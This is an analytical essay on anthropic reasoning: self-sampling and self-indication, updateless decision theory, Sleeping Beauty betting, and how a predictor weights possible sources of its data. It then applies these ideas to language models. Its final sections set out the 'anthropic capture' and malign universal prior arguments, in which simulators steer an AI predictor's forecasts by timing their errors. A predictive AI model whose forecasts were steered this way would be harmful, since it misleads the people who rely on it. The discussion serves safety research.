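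pᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + ...).

In a bet involving exact duplicates, there is nothing left to find out once you have decided whose winnings matter, whereas in a bet on a coin you would still have to find out how often it lands heads. The same reply applies to Azhar and colleagues, because maximising the share of observers who are right already assumes that every observer counts equally.

### Why not simply treat them alike?

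Many people feel that we should divide our credence equally among duplicates because we have no reason to favour any of them. Adlam replies with an old objection to such principles, that having no reason to favour any outcome doesn't tell us which outcomes to treat equally. Suppose we drop a needle on a floor whose boards are as wide as the needle is long. If every angle between the needle and the cracks is equally likely, the needle crosses a crack with probability 2/π, or about 0.64. If instead every distance that the needle could span across the boards is equally likely, the probability is 0.5.

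We can settle the matter for a real needle by looking at how people drop it. Someone who doesn't aim will produce all angles about equally often, unlike someone who aims at the cracks. But no process dropped Dr Evil into one body rather than the other, so there is no similar process to examine in his case. Adlam thinks a physicalist should be suspicious of counting one share per conscious person, even though it seems obvious to us, because it gives consciousness a special role.

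Adlam's view is hardest to accept when one kind of duplicate far outnumbers the other. If you have a thousand exact duplicates and know that none of them is a simulation, you can be certain that you aren't one either. If you know instead that one of the thousand is a simulation, it seems that you should still be nearly certain that you aren't, but Adlam denies that this follows. She argues that the two cases differ sharply however many duplicates there are, because in the first you know that your experiences are incompatible with being a simulation, and in the second you know that they are compatible with it.

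She is right that the two cases differ in this way. But her view also permits you to be 99 per cent confident that you are the single simulation. Most people would consider that unreasonable, even if they can't point to a process that makes it unreasonable.

### Ninety-one copies and one family

Dai (2007) had reached a similar conclusion about concern with a different argument. *against UD+ASSA, part 1* describes a case in which a mad scientist has destroyed your brain while scanning it and now runs you as a computer simulation. You can't escape, but he will support your family if you win a game. He throws a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and asks whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. The copies are identical and deterministic, so they must all give the same answer.

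Dai supposes that each of the ten results occurs in some universe. The nine universes without a 0 contain one copy of you each, and the universe with a 0 contains 91. If all copies weigh the same, the ASSA gives

P(0) = 91 / (91 + 9) = 0.91.

If you answer "yes" because 0 is so probable, the scientist supports your family in only one universe out of ten. If you answer "no", he supports them in nine. Dai would answer "no". The number of copies doesn't matter to him here because it makes no difference to his family.

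A reader of Dai's repost, *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, replied that 0.91 may still be correct. You only have to remember that the scientist pays once per universe, not once per copy. If the die landed on 0, 91 copies share the credit for a single payment, so each can count only 1/91 of it as her own doing. Taking the support of the family in one universe as 1, the values of the answers are

"yes": 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01

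"no": 0.09 × 1 = 0.09.

"No" is again nine times as good. This defends the ASSA against the charge that it leads to bad decisions, but it also supports Dai's main point, because the calculation multiplies the weight of one universe by 91 and then divides it by 91.

The advice would change if the prize went to the copies. If each winner received a pleasant afternoon, "yes" would produce 91 pleasant afternoons and "no" would produce nine. Stathis Papaioannou made this point in the original discussion, saying that the conflict arises because the scientist copies you but not your family.

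Finney asked what would happen if the copies ran for hours or days and became 91 different people. He thought it would then seem compelling that you were probably in the larger group, but you would still answer "no" for your family's sake. He concluded that the case can't discredit the 0.91, because people would ignore a probability here even if they fully believed it. Dai agreed that they would ignore it, and asked why anyone should calculate it.

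The case also assumes that each copy adds the same weight. Another reader pointed out that, under the universal distribution, a program needs extra bits to specify which copy you are. If the 91 copies divide the weight of their universe among themselves, the probability of a 0 is 1/10 and the conflict disappears. Whether they do depends, as in the two rooms, on which pointers are shortest.

### Choosing a rule instead of a credence

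Dai thinks the ASSA seems natural because nobody has been able to copy minds. Without copying, the weight of your own moment and the weight of the outcomes you can affect always rise and fall together, so it doesn't matter which you use. When the two weights don't change together, only the outcomes matter to the choice. He described UDASSA as a stepping stone to a more general kind of rationality, and later developed updateless decision theory (UDT).

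Ordinarily, a person observes something, revises her probabilities and then picks the best action. A person who follows UDT chooses without revising her probabilities. In the version that Dai calls UDT1.1, she considers rules that each specify what to do after every possible observation, and follows the one with the best results across all the worlds she cares about.

One of Dai's examples shows the difference. Someone has copied you and given one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. You see a 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each receives $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. A probability of being copy 1 doesn't help, because you can already see your number. If you just ask which option is better, your copy will probably reach the same answer, and you will both get nothing. If you choose between rules instead, you can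 pick "choose A on seeing 1 and B on seeing 2", which earns each of you $10.

For the die, you only have two rules to compare. "Always answer no" supports the family in nine universes and "always answer yes" in one. To compare them, you need a weight for each universe, but not a probability of being in it. Dai suggested that the weights express how much you care about each universe. In that case, a person who answers "yes" because the universe with a 0 matters far more to her than the other nine has unusual priorities, but she isn't wrong about the die. Dai admitted that this way of thinking looks very alien and doubted that any of us could practise it.

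Dai found that UDT also has difficulties in cases where the result depends on how long an agent deliberates, or on how easy the agent is to predict, as well as on what it finally does. He proposed another version, UDT2, to deal with these cases, but wasn't very happy with it.

### What should Sleeping Beauty pay?

Armstrong applied this approach to the Sleeping Beauty problem and called the result anthropic decision theory. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin landed tails, a drug then erases her memory of Monday and she wakes again on Tuesday. On waking, she gives heads a probability of 1/2 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA.

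Armstrong instead asks how much Sleeping Beauty should pay for a coupon, offered at each waking, that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell her wakings apart, so she will make the same choice every time. If she pays £x, she loses £x once on heads and gains £(1 − x) twice on tails.

Suppose Beauty is selfless, by which we mean that she will spend all her money on some cause and cares about nothing else. Her expected gain is

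1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. Someone who was sure to get one coupon and thought tails had a probability of 2/3 would pay the same, so she acts as if heads had a probability of 1/3. A Beauty who adds up the welfare of all her wakings reaches the same price. If she cares about their average welfare instead, the two gains on tails count as one:

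1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x.

She should pay at most £1/2, as if heads had a probability of 1/2.

Selfishness is harder to define. Armstrong treats the wakings as two people, Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except in name. On tails both exist, and on heads only one does, with each equally likely to be the one. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, so on heads she loses nothing if Snow White is the one who exists. A psychologically selfish Beauty regards whoever exists on heads as herself, because that person has the same mind, but on tails she still cares about only one of the two.

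| What Beauty cares about | Expected gain at price x | Highest price | Gain at 60p | Acts as if P(heads) were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cause, or total welfare | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 | +10p | 1/3 |
| Average welfare | 1/2 − x | £1/2 | −10p | 1/2 |
| Herself, physically | 1/2 − 3x/4 | £2/3 | +5p | 1/3 |
| Herself, psychologically | 1/2 − x | £1/2 | −10p | 1/2 |

At 60p, some of these women should buy the coupon and others should refuse it, though they agree about the coin, the drug and the payments. Armstrong derives the prices from three principles. First, Beauty can commit herself on Sunday to a later choice if she will still remember the commitment and share its aim. Second, the right choice doesn't depend on how a situation came about if the people, options, results and probabilities are the same. He needs this for cases like the two rooms, where nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment.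 Third, two situations call for the same choice if the linked decisions open to the agents give each agent the same utilities in both. He uses this only for selfish agents, who can't bind one another. A causal decision theorist may reject this third principle, because the choice at one waking doesn't cause the choice at the other.

We can't tell from the prices what Beauty believes. If she accepts SSA but treats her choice as settling what happens at both wakings, she counts the gain on tails twice and pays up to £2/3. If she accepts SIA and counts only the waking she is in, her expected gain at price x is 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x, so she also pays up to £2/3. We therefore can't use bets to decide between the two rules until we know what she cares about and what she thinks her choice controls.

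The problem of the reference class also turns into a question about concern. Suppose a Beauty who cares about average welfare includes Neal's Prince, who wakes twice however the coin lands. Her average is now over three wakings on heads and four on tails, and she breaks even when

x/3 = 2(1 − x)/4,

which gives a price of 60p. She acts as if heads had a probability of 2/5, exactly what SSA gave when the Prince's wakings were in the class. A second Prince would change the price to 62.5p and the corresponding probability to 3/8. It seems absurd that his presence should be evidence about a coin, but it is less surprising that a person's choices depend on whose welfare she averages.

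Armstrong treats the doomsday argument in the same way. Suppose there will be 200 trillion humans in all if humanity survives and 200 billion if it goes extinct, each with probability 1/2. One coupon pays £1 if humanity survives, and another pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. A person who wants to raise average welfare should value the second coupon about 500 times as highly, because it may pay out in the small population, where £1 raises the average a thousand times as much as in the large one. She can do so without being more afraid of extinction than anyone else.

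Armstrong says the presumptuous philosopher should bet at even odds if he is selfish, but should bet heavily on the larger universe if he cares about total welfare, because so many copies of him will share in the winnings. The first answer requires psychological selfishness, since by Armstrong's own classification a physically selfish philosopher would bet as heavily as one who cares about total welfare.

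The calculations so far assume identical agents. Armstrong extends them to non-identical agents by letting each agent accept a link between their decisions, such as "we will both buy below this price", if the link comes true whenever both believe it. He leaves open how agents with conflicting interests should divide the gains.

### Testing theories without the credences

A person who follows Armstrong can buy coupons without deciding between 1/2 and 1/3, but an astronomer wants to know which theory is true. Azhar and colleagues argue that excluding any theory by observation would be essentially impossible without assuming typicality.

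Adlam thinks this exaggerates the loss. Most scientific predictions give the probability that a system in one state will later be in another, rather than what someone somewhere will see. The theory's laws determine this probability, however many such systems exist. If a theory predicts that an atom will probably decay within an hour and it doesn't, that counts against the theory whatever the size of the universe. As for the worry that we might be Boltzmann brains with no real atom in front of us, she suggests that science can start by assuming we aren't and then check whether the resulting beliefs fit together.

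This preserves much of ordinary science, but in a vast enough universe some atoms of this kind do one thing and some do the other, and a sceptic can ask why the one we saw should count as evidence. Adlam also accepts that a few predictions don't have this form, including those about the values of constants and global features of a universe. She agrees that in the model of red and blue cycles, we could predict the colour we will see only by using self-locating credences. Bostrom's choice between a background radiation of 2.7 and 3.1 kelvin looks like another such case.

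Her view of evidence makes the restriction explicit, since she holds that purely self-locating information should never change one's credences about which world is actual. One can ensure this by assigning credences to worlds first, then dividing each world's share among the people in it. She thinks this supports those who keep the probability of heads at 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. In the two rooms, this means answering 1/2 both in the dark and under a lamp that shows a 1, which nobody who updates by Bayes' rule can do.

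Armstrong's method recovers part of what the astronomer loses. Suppose the two theories about the radiation are equally probable beforehand and predict the same number of observers. Suppose also that, on the 3.1 theory, one observer in a billion is a freak who sees 2.7. Everyone who sees 2.7 may bet on the 2.7 theory. If that theory is true, nearly all observers win, and if it is false, only one in a billion loses. Anyone who cares about total welfare should therefore accept odds of up to about a billion to one, just as if the reading had confirmed the theory.

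But suppose the prize works as in Dai's case, where a cause receives a single payment in each world if the people there who see 2.7 name the right theory. Some people see 2.7 in both worlds, so naming either the 2.7 theory or the 3.1 theory wins the payment in only one of them. With equal priors, the astronomer has no reason to prefer either answer, even though she has just measured 2.7.

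## How does a predictor condition on evidence seen from one place?

A person who bets can let her own priorities decide how much each observer counts, as Armstrong's Beauty does. That doesn't help a predictor, because its next observation may differ between the possible sources of its data. It has to assign probabilities to that observation based on the data it has already received, such as the pictures from one camera, without a description of the world or of the camera's place in it.

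Even with a complete description of a universe, a predictor's forecast can depend on how it weights the places where it might be. Hutter's example of a tiny universe is the string 001011011. Someone who knows that she is at its centre can work out that 0010 lies to her left and 1011 to her right. Suppose a predictor has the whole string but not its own starting point. It reads from left to right and has so far received 01. That pair occurs in three places, starting at the second, fourth and seventh digits. The next digit is 0 if the predictor started at the second digit, and 1 if it started at the fourth or seventh. If the three places are equally likely, the probability of a 1 is 2/3. If the earliest place has half the weight and the others a quarter each, the probability is 1/2.

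A predictor therefore needs a probability for each pair of a world and a place in it from which the data might come. If w is a world and a is a place in w, then

P(next item is q | data) = sum over all pairs (w, a) of P(w, a | data) × P(q arrives at a | w, and the data arrived at a).

*Science in a Very Large Universe* uses the same formula for a single theory and takes the weights of the places from the xerographic distribution. Even a deterministic theory with fully specified starting conditions doesn't determine those weights. Srednicki and Hartle (2010) add in *The Xerographic Distribution* that only a hypothetical observer outside the universe could completely check a theory's predictions about what the universe contains. A predictor inside the universe can check them only against what reaches its location.

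### One camera or a thousand

Suppose two worlds are possible, each with a prior probability of 1/2. The small world has one camera, which shows a picture E. The large world has 1,000 cameras, and ten of them show E. If a predictor receives E from its camera, how probable is the small world?

We could take the evidence to be that some camera shows E. This is certain in both worlds, so

P(small | some camera shows E) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

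This existence rule ignores evidence about where in a world the observer is, and assumes that only facts about what a world contains can count for or against it. Neal's full non-indexical conditioning makes the same assumption, as did Hartle and Srednicki in their first paper. Random sampling from the narrowest reference class amounts to the same rule. *The No-Boundary Measure in the Regime of Eternal Inflation* (2010) gives each of the n instances of our data a 1/n chance of being us. These chances add up to 1, so n has no effect on the result.

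The sampling rule treats the predictor's camera as a random sample from all the cameras in its world. This is the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with every camera in the reference class. The likelihood of E is 1 in the small world and 10/1,000 in the large one, which gives

P(small | E) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.01) = 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

The counting rule instead weights each world by the number of its cameras that could be the predictor's. This is the self-indication assumption (SIA), and it gives

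P(small | E) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 10) = 1/11, or about 0.09.

The large world scores poorly under the sampling rule because a camera there would usually have shown something else, but it scores well under the counting rule because ten of its cameras could have produced the data.

### The next picture

Suppose the small world's camera will show a flash next, and so will two of the ten matching cameras in the large world. If we treat the ten as equally likely to be the source of our data, as *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) does with all the instances of our data, the probability of a flash is P(small) × 1 + P(large) × 0.2.

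| Rule | P(small) after E | P(flash next) | P(small) after E and a flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sampling | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Counting | 0.091 | 0.273 | 0.333 |

The existence rule is inconsistent with its own forecast. A flash had a probability of 0.6, so by Bayes' rule, seeing one should raise the probability of the small world to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. But each world contains a camera that shows E and then a flash, so the existence rule gives 1/2 again. If there is no flash, the probability of the small world falls to zero. The predictor's expected probability for the small world after the next picture is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, although its probability now is 0.5. Anyone who wants to answer 1/2 both in the dark room and under the lamp has the same problem.

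The sampling and counting rules avoid it because each corresponds to a fixed prior over pairs of worlds and cameras. Under the sampling rule, the small world's camera has a prior of 1/2 and each camera in the large world has 1/2,000. Under the counting rule, each of the 1,001 cameras has 1/1,001. Every new picture rules out the pairs that don't match it, and the others keep their relative weights. The existence rule has no such fixed prior, because it redivides the large world's half among whichever cameras still match. A predictor could apply the existence rule once, when it starts, and use Bayes' rule from then on, but its forecasts would then depend on which picture counted as the start.

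Random specks in the pictures would also move the existence rule's answer to about 1/11, because ten matching cameras are about ten times as likely as one to produce any exact pattern of specks. Neal's method usually agrees with SIA for the same reason.

### Can the data show which weights are right?

*Science in a Very Large Universe* treats the weights given to places as an assumption that observations can test. Suppose a theory predicts a million Boltzmann brains with exactly our present data for every ordinary observer. One more orderly observation would then favour, by up to about a million to one, giving weight only to places near a Big Bang over weighting all the places equally. Scientists who don't share the sceptic's doubts about memory therefore have a reason to assume that they are untypical in such a universe.

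The camera example shows why such a test can be less independent than it looks. A flash is about 3.6 times as probable under the sampling rule as under the counting rule, but only because the sampling rule already strongly favoured the small world. Eight of the ten matching cameras in the large world show no flash, and a predictor attached to one of those eight would get evidence favouring the counting rule by about 92 to 1. Two predictors in the same world can therefore reach opposite conclusions about which assumption is better, because each tests its assumption about places with data from a single place.

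### Solomonoff induction and the missing question

According to Christiano, a predictor that uses Solomonoff induction never has to work out separately which observer it is. It only compares the weights of the programs that reproduce its data and continue with each possible next item. Christiano thinks we run into trouble only if we use the method to predict what the universe contains and then ask which of its inhabitants we should expect to be.

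He is right about the procedure. But a program that produces the data by generating a world also needs a pointer to the right camera. The pointer's length determines how much weight that camera gets, so the answer to which observer the predictor is depends on the pointer lengths.

The two-room results also hold for the cameras if both worlds have equally long programs. If the pointers are addresses of equal length, the result is 1/11, as under the counting rule. If the pointers number the cameras, the result is 0.99, as under the sampling rule, because the small world's only camera needs no bits, while each camera in the large world needs ten bits, which reduce that camera's weight to 1/1,024.

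Other pointers agree with neither rule. Suppose that pointers number the cameras but one of the ten matching cameras stands at a pole, which a two-bit pointer can pick out. The probability of the small world is then

1 / (1 + 1/4 + 9/1,024), or about 0.79.

Within the large world, the camera at the pole has about 97 per cent of the matching weight, although nobody chose to favour it. The probability of a flash is therefore about 0.99 if that camera will show one and about 0.80 if it won't.

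A program could imitate the existence rule with a pointer that means "find a camera that shows E". Such a pointer would have to contain E, which would make it longer and so lower its weight in both worlds. If the data so far consist of a million bits that no program can compress, the pointer is at least about a million bits long, and its weight is negligible compared with that of a ten-bit pointer.

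A long pointer adds only a limited amount to a predictor's total expected error. Solomonoff's upper limit on the total expected squared error rises by (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, for each bit in the program that describes the data. Hutter's estimates for picking out the Sun, the Earth and one person come to 111 bits, which raise the limit by about 38 over an infinite stream. But a limit on the total guarantees little about the error at any particular moment. If the data so far fit two cameras equally well and the cameras are about to show different things, the forecast depends on their pointers.

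Hutter forecasts by running only the shortest pair of world and observer programs further. He uses a video camera as the observer to avoid having to model a human being. A shorter world program may require a longer observer program. For example, a model of the planets with the Sun at the centre can be simpler than one with the Earth there, but it needs an extra change of coordinates to reproduce what an astronomer on Earth sees. If both models are equally accurate, the Sun-centred one is better only if it saves more bits than the change of coordinates adds. Keeping a single pair also means losing the counting rule's answer of 1/11, which comes from adding up ten equally long programs.

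### A camera pointed at the internet

Large language models are also predictors, trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, suggested that we might understand such a model as a predictor of what a "camera" will show. They adapted the idea from a report by Christiano and others about a system that predicts the footage from a vault containing a diamond. To predict well, that system must model the vault, the world around it, and how the camera turns part of that world into pictures.

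For a language model, the camera is the whole procedure that produces the training data. People write things, some of their writing reaches the internet, and developers copy it, filter it and split it into tokens. If something could never have entered the training data this way, we can't access it through the model.

A trained predictor's weights for worlds and places could come from how somebody selected its training data, whereas an observer who merely finds herself somewhere has no such data. Suppose engineers train a predictor on single pictures from 500 small worlds and 500 large ones of the kind described above. If they use every picture, 500 copies of E come from small worlds and 5,000 from large ones, so an ideally trained predictor gives the small world a probability of 1/11 given E. If they instead pick a world at random for each training example and then pick one of its cameras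 at random, that probability is 0.99, as under the sampling rule. If they use every picture but first delete duplicates within each world, E occurs once per world and the probability is 1/2.

Developers of language models make similar choices when they decide whether to remove repeated documents. But all their training text comes from one world. A model can learn from the frequencies in that text how often a passage comes from one kind of source or another, but it can't learn directly from them how to compare a small possible world with a large one.

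### Prompts as evidence

A prompt is text that a user gives a language model to continue. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, the prompt works as a condition, and the model's continuation reflects the states of the world that would most probably have put this text in front of the camera. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an earlier post about the same idea, gives the example of a prompt that introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid hits the Earth. A sufficiently good model would take into account how society had changed by then, and whether the broadcast had to go out early because communications were about to fail.

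Conditioning on a later event can also change what a model infers about earlier ones. If a prompt reports that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is probably there today. The inference depends on what else the model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a report that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, while one that had learned that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

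A prompt can only specify what the camera shows. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the footage may look the same as if the diamond were still in the vault. Conditioning on footage of a diamond therefore isn't the same as conditioning on the diamond being there. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "observation conditional" for the kind of condition a prompt can impose.

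A version of GPT-3.5, a language model made by OpenAI, illustrates the difference. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want), the model wrote that there is no single solution. When the prompt also described the text as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. On the camera hypothesis, the added detail gave more weight to sources that claim to solve the problem, whether or not they do.

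### How far do trained models fit the picture?

A model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily work this way. Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives. For example, a language model might be a loose collection of rules of thumb, or it might imitate one author at a time. They think imitating a single author would become inadequate as models improve, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. They expect a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events, which affect the text less. This is a reasonable argument that some knowledge of the world helps with prediction, but it doesn't show that a model represents worlds and cameras separately or assigns probabilities to pairs of them.

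A reader of the online version of the paper by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues objected that their picture of hidden states and backward inference seemed extremely strong and probably false. One of them replied that they didn't expect a model to literally contain a network of hidden states or make backward inferences, and that they meant these as ways of thinking about how a predictor might work. The hypothesis is then mainly about what a model will output, so we have to test it by checking whether the outputs change with the evidence as the picture implies.

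A language model predicts later tokens from earlier ones in a document, but the documents need not arrive in the order people wrote them. The predictor must therefore also estimate when developers collected the text. If a prompt looks like an article from 2050, it might be a genuine article from a collection that extends to 2050, or it might be present-day fiction.

Suppose a predictor gives a probability of one in 1,000 to the collection's reaching 2050, in which case one document in 100 would really date from that year. Suppose that otherwise one document in 20,000 falsely carries that date. The probability that the article is genuine is then about

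(1/1,000 × 1/100) / (1/1,000 × 1/100 + 1/20,000) = 1/6.

Such a predictor would mostly continue the article as fiction, even if it could make good forecasts about 2050.

Hubinger and colleagues found weak signs of something similar in GPT-3.5. One version often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. But the effect was irregular, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when the date was changed to 2100. The model also missed obvious clues that a predictor good at comparing possible sources should have noticed. It accepted an article about snow in New York dated July, and one about success in the midterm elections dated to a year with no midterms.

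These were informal trials on models available by early 2023, and they don't establish how later models treat dates. The version of GPT-3.5 that continued the titles had also been trained further using human feedback, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether the camera picture was the best way to understand such models. When they tried some of the prompts on an older model without this training, always taking its most probable continuation, it mostly repeated itself or reproduced memorised text.

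*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* raises a more basic doubt about whether learning to predict text amounts to learning how probable different states of the world are, because people write more about some things than others, and they write fiction. The post suggests that this may not matter much in practice, since even an imperfect model contains much of the information we would want from it. That may be enough to get a useful essay out of a model, but it doesn't justify treating the model's output as a calibrated forecast about the world.

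To make dates more reliable, Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling every training document with its date and web address as accurately as possible. In the example above, if only one document in ten million falsely carried a 2050 label, the probability that the article is genuine would rise from about 1/6 to 0.99. They also suggest training on documents in the order people wrote them, so that the model always has to predict later text from earlier text. But a label is still only part of what the camera shows, and somebody could have faked it.

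## Can simulated copies of its evidence mislead a predictor?

Someone could run a computer simulation that reproduces everything a predictor has ever received, labels included, and then continues however they choose. If the predictor gives enough weight to the possibility that its data comes from such simulations, its forecasts depend partly on what the simulators want it to forecast. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. The simulators don't have to break into the predictor's computer or alter its data, because their influence comes entirely from the weights the predictor gives to possible sources of that data.

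### Two sources that agree so far

Suppose that only two sources fit a predictor's data. One is a physical instrument, which has a weight of 0.8 and will give the symbol 1 next with probability 0.1. The other is a simulation, which has a weight of 0.2 and is certain to give a 1. The forecast is

P(1) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

If the data really come from the instrument, the correct probability of a 1 is 0.1, so the possibility of a simulation has nearly tripled the forecast. If a 0 appears next, it rules out the simulation, and later forecasts depend on the instrument alone. If a 1 appears, as it will one time in ten, the simulation's weight rises to 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71.

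Solomonoff's limit on total error has a counterpart for any mixture of sources. If the true source starts with weight w, the expected squared errors add up to at most half the natural logarithm of 1/w. When w is 0.8, the limit is about 0.11, and the error of 0.18 contributes only about 0.03 once squared. If the instrument's weight is just 0.01, the forecast is 0.991 instead of 0.1, and the squared error is about 0.79. That is still well within the limit, which is now about 2.3. A predictor can therefore stay within the limit while making a million perfect forecasts and then one that is almost completely wrong, and that forecast may be the one that matters.

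In the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one commenter used the limit to argue that a predictor of this kind is safe. Another replied that a source with its own aims can stay well within the limit by choosing carefully when to be wrong, or by being wrong about options that nobody is likely to take.

The second possibility is worse because no later data correct the error. Suppose a 1 means that restarting a plant leads to an accident, and an engineer will restart it only if the risk is below 0.2. She would have gone ahead with the instrument's figure of 0.1, but she doesn't with the forecast of 0.28. Without a restart, no symbol arrives that could rule out the simulation, so she gets the same forecast the next day.

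### The argument in steps

The example simply assumed that the simulation had a weight of 0.2. The argument for anthropic capture tries to show that a capable predictor would give simulations a substantial weight:

1. In some of the worlds that the predictor takes into account, somebody can run a simulation that produces the data it has received. This is a claim about computers and civilisations, and it needs no sampling assumption.
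2. Simulated sources have a substantial share of the total weight. This step depends on the sampling assumption. If all copies count equally, there must be many simulations. Under the universal distribution, one simulation with a short enough pointer will do.
3. Past data don't distinguish a good simulation from the physical source. This needs only Bayes' rule, since two sources that give the data the same probability keep their relative weights.
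4. The simulators have a reason to depart from the physical source when a forecast will affect an important decision. This is a claim about their motives.
5. The forecast at that moment therefore moves towards whatever the simulators choose. This follows by the same arithmetic as the 0.28.

An example with two worlds shows how much the second step depends on the sampling assumption. The worlds have equal priors and equally long programs, but one contains only the physical source, while the other also contains 999 simulations of it.

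| Rule | Total weight of simulations |
|---|---|
| SIA | 0.998 |
| SSA, with only sources of these data in the class | 0.50 |
| SSA, with a million unrelated sources in each world added to the class | 0.998 |
| Universal distribution, simulations' pointers 20 bits longer than the physical source's | 0.0005 |
| The same, but one simulation's pointer is 5 bits shorter than the physical source's | 0.94 |

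Under the universal distribution, 999 simulations can be negligible, and a single one in a conspicuous place can outweigh everything else.

### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

According to nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, Christiano made the argument in a 2016 blog post. Nostalgebraist says it never made sense to them. The argument concerns the universal prior, which is the universal distribution used as a predictor's starting point. A short program can generate a simple world and run it for a very long time. If intelligent beings evolve there, they may discover that their world has simple laws, conclude that it has some weight in the universal prior, and try to use that weight to influence people elsewhere who base decisions on the prior.

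Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains how the shortest program for some data could take such a detour. In a hypothetical version of the programming language Python where every character outside quotation marks must be typed ten times, the shortest way to write almost any program would be to put ordinary Python between quotation marks and add one command that runs it. Similarly, the shortest program for a predictor's data might simulate another world whose inhabitants simulate ours.

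Humans could in principle do the same to others. One of Xu's examples is a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control what this program contributes to the universal prior by moving iron. The program is long, so it has little weight, but people with a complete theory of physics could look for places that shorter programs would read.

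Xu estimates that a simple world of simulators might take only about 16 bytes to specify. The estimate is based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. It includes the rules, a starting pattern and a way of reading out one cell. Nobody knows whether such a small starting pattern would lead to intelligent life, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the total.

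The simulators also have an advantage that Xu, following Christiano, calls the anthropic update. They can ignore data streams that nobody uses for important decisions, and predictors whose universal machines give the simulators' world little weight. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine, and that one in a thousand decisions is important. On these guesses, ignoring the rest saves the simulators the equivalent of 30 to 40 bits.

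For Wyeth, the answer depends on whether the program that goes through the simulators is shorter than the one that goes through the physical source. The simulators' program must include their world's laws, but it saves most of the bits needed to point to a planet with a predictor on it, because the simulators look for such planets themselves. The available estimates don't settle whether the laws take more bits than this saves. Hutter's figures for locating one person add up to 111 bits, while Xu's 16 bytes for a world's laws are 128 bits. Even if the simulators saved all 111 bits, their program would be 17 bits longer and have less than a hundred-thousandth of the physical source's weight. If they instead saved the 300 bits that Finney allowed for locating a brain-sized region, their program would be 172 bits shorter. But if their world's laws took 1,000 bytes, it would be thousands of bits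 longer, even with that saving.

Wyeth also quotes Wei Dai's version of the argument, which doesn't require the simulators to live in a simpler world. Their world has the same laws as the predictor's but a different starting state, and they run a trillion simulations of the predictor's planet. Dai argues that a pointer to any one of these simulations is about as long as a pointer to the real planet, so together the simulations get far more weight than the real planet.

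This is the problem of the two rooms again. If every pointer is an address of the same length, the simulations together have a trillion times the real planet's weight. If a pointer must specify the group of simulations and then a number within it, the number takes about 40 bits, which cancels the trillionfold advantage. A commenter on Wyeth's post therefore denies that running a trillion simulations gives the simulators' world a trillion times the weight that running one would.

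Simulated sources should also lose weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. Dai answers that the simulators can stop a simulation after intervening in it and start a new one from an untouched copy, so the simulated sources' total weight never falls. Wyeth replies that a full description of a simulated source must also specify when the simulators intervene. Fewer than 2,048 moments can be described in ten bits or fewer, so moments with short descriptions must become rare. A predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation, but Wyeth concedes that this might take many years.

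### Why a better prompt doesn't help

Hubinger and colleagues extend the argument to language models and other trained predictors, and describe two ways capture could happen. The predictor might give simulations a high prior weight, perhaps because it predicts that some future AI will run many of them for this purpose. The problem then exists whatever the prompt contains. Or the prompt might describe something so unlikely that a simulation becomes the better explanation. Their example is a lucky result from a truly random number generator, which a simulator could easily arrange.

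Suppose that simulations have a weight of one in a million, and that one simulation in a thousand would make a coin land heads every time. A prompt reports 20 heads in a row. A real coin does this about once in a million attempts, so the physical explanation is still about a thousand times as probable as the simulated one. With 30 heads, both explanations have a probability of about one in a billion. The predictor then gives a simulation a probability of about one half, so half the weight of its forecast depends on what simulators would do next.

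For many other dangers, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding something to the prompt. For example, a user who fears that the model will attribute a text to a hostile AI can make the text appear to come from a time before such systems existed. But a simulation can contain any date, a genuine-looking web address, or a statement that nothing in it is simulated. No prompt can rule out a simulation, because a prompt specifies only what the camera shows, and a simulator can make the camera show anything. The user can only keep her prompts plausible enough that they don't favour simulation as the explanation, which limits what she can ask about.

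Hubinger and colleagues consider two other ways a predictor might avoid this problem, but they doubt both. First, the model might not represent simulations at all, since training doesn't require it to. But if it learns a general method of searching for explanations of its data, simulations will be among the explanations it finds. Second, the model might represent the possibility of simulation without letting it affect its forecasts, much as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. That would require something more like an agent with its own policy, and they chose to work with predictors to avoid building such agents.

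### Would any good reasoner agree?

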